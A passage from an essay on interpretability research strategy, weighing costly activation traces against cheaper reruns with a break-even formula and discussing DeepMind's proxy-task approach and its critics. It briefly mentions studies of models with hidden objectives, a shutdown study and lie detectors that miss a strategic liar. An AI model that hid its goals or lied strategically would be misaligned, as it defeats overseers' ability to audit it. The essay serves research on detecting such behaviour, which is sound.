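So the method that costs less per expected answer should come first. With 50 reruns of each version and two days of a researcher's time, *c* is about $2,700. That is $6,750 per expected answer for the transfer question, compared with $120,000 for the trace. With 1,000 reruns of each version, *c* rises to about $23,600, nearly twice the cost of the trace. If *q* stays the same, the reruns then cost $59,000 per expected answer and should still come first. But if *g* were as high as 25%, the trace would cost $48,000 per expected answer and should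 come first instead.

### Quick results and basic science

The DeepMind team bases its version of the rule partly on its own disappointing work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how well they reconstructed activations while keeping few features active. The team now says this early work taught it little about whether SAEs could make activations readable in general. It learned far more by trying them on specific tasks, such as the probing test that contradicted its prediction.

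The team calls these proxy tasks because their objective results track progress towards a larger goal. It suggests spending a few days on the simple methods, which were enough for its shutdown study, before trying anything elaborate. For open-ended work, the team aims to see signs of success within two weeks. If researchers still have no task on which their insight helps, the team advises extending the time limit only once.

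It acknowledges that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that caught only explicit admissions could get a perfect score but still miss a strategic liar. The task can also be about understanding, as in the auditing game with a hidden objective, so the rule doesn't exclude mechanistic study.

Ngo supported the objection from the opening section with the examples of Newton and Darwin, who would have struggled to predict how their theories would change the world, especially before working them out. He asked what would have happened if they had considered only plans they expected to succeed within ten years. He also complained that much of AI safety no longer tries to solve the central problem, but later clarified that he mainly meant other kinds of work. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest, incremental steps.

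The blogger yogesh raises a different objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, distinguishing research scored by what it teaches about the model from research scored by how much it improves a chosen measure. Work on internals takes resources that purely behavioural work doesn't need, but under the DeepMind team's approach it has to beat behavioural baselines on the same measure. The projects that survive are therefore those that improved the measure, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. In yogesh's view, researchers should commit to one aim or the other.

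The blogger yogesh's main example is the natural-language autoencoder, which yogesh argues fails to explain the model because nobody can tell which part of an activation produced the description. yogesh argues that it may also fail as a safety tool, because the description may include things the activation does not contain. The safety claim is harder to accept, given the tool's successes described in the previous section, but the example does show that a tool can succeed on a task without explaining how a model works.

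The break-even rule has no place for what a trace teaches beyond the question at hand. Adding a term *B* for that knowledge gives

(1 − *q*) × *g* × *V* + *B* > *C*

A failed trace might still produce a better tool, which would lower *C* or raise *g* for later questions. Ngo argues, in effect, that *B* is sometimes enormous and that nobody can estimate it beforehand. That is a good reason to fund some work with no visible use, but it does not help anyone choose between two such projects, and it could justify any amount of spending on either.

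The DeepMind team accepts much of this. It agrees that some of the field should do basic science, though its members disagree about how much. The team thinks curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies, because many researchers enjoy it most, so the next person deciding what to work on should usually choose something more practical. It treats the two-week limit as a point at which to make a deliberate decision, and allows longer periods where experiments take longer.

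This reply is reasonable if the DeepMind team is right about how researchers are distributed, but the team gives only its judgement on that point, not a count. Its leading example, the steering work on Sonnet 4.5 by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, also gives Ngo some support. According to the team, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not especially helpful during the research. The team considers his group unusually good at exploration and doubts that many others could relax the limits as safely.

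Short time limits are harder to defend for transcoders, because a single project of a few weeks could rarely justify training one. The team supports building shared tools once researchers have identified what is holding them back. Still, the work of building a tool makes the method look unattractive to the first laboratory, even though the next may find the same method simple once the tool exists.

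### What automation would change

Anthropic suggested in 2025 that AI assistance might help researchers make sense of traces of longer texts. If AI agents could do the 120 hours of work for a few dollars, *C* would be close to zero, and the original rule would favour a trace whenever *g* was above zero.

That conclusion ignores wrong answers. Let *w* be the chance that the trace produces a convincing but false account after the cheap methods have failed, and *L* the loss from acting on it. Leaving *B* aside, the rule becomes

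(1 − *q*) × (*g* × *V* − *w* × *L*) > *C*

Even a trace that took no resources to run would then be worthwhile only if *gV* is greater than *wL*. Suppose *g* is 10%, *w* is 20%, and a false account does as much harm as a true one does good. Using the trace would then do more harm than good on average, and running it more often would not help. Transcoders that misstate a computation would raise *w*, as would AI analysts whose errors people notice late, which happened in the Hugging Face investigation.

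Automation also makes the competing methods cheaper. CHIVE already proposes causes and edits prompts without a person, so *q* may rise while *C* falls, leaving fewer questions that need a trace. But reruns would still require as much computing, because each one has to generate a long episode. An automated trace could become the cheaper method for rare behaviour that takes tens of thousands of runs to measure.

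If tracing took fewer resources, researchers could also measure *g* and *w*. They could run an automated tracer on hundreds of model organisms with known causes, count the correct and the convincingly wrong accounts, and replace the assumed values in the table with measured ones.
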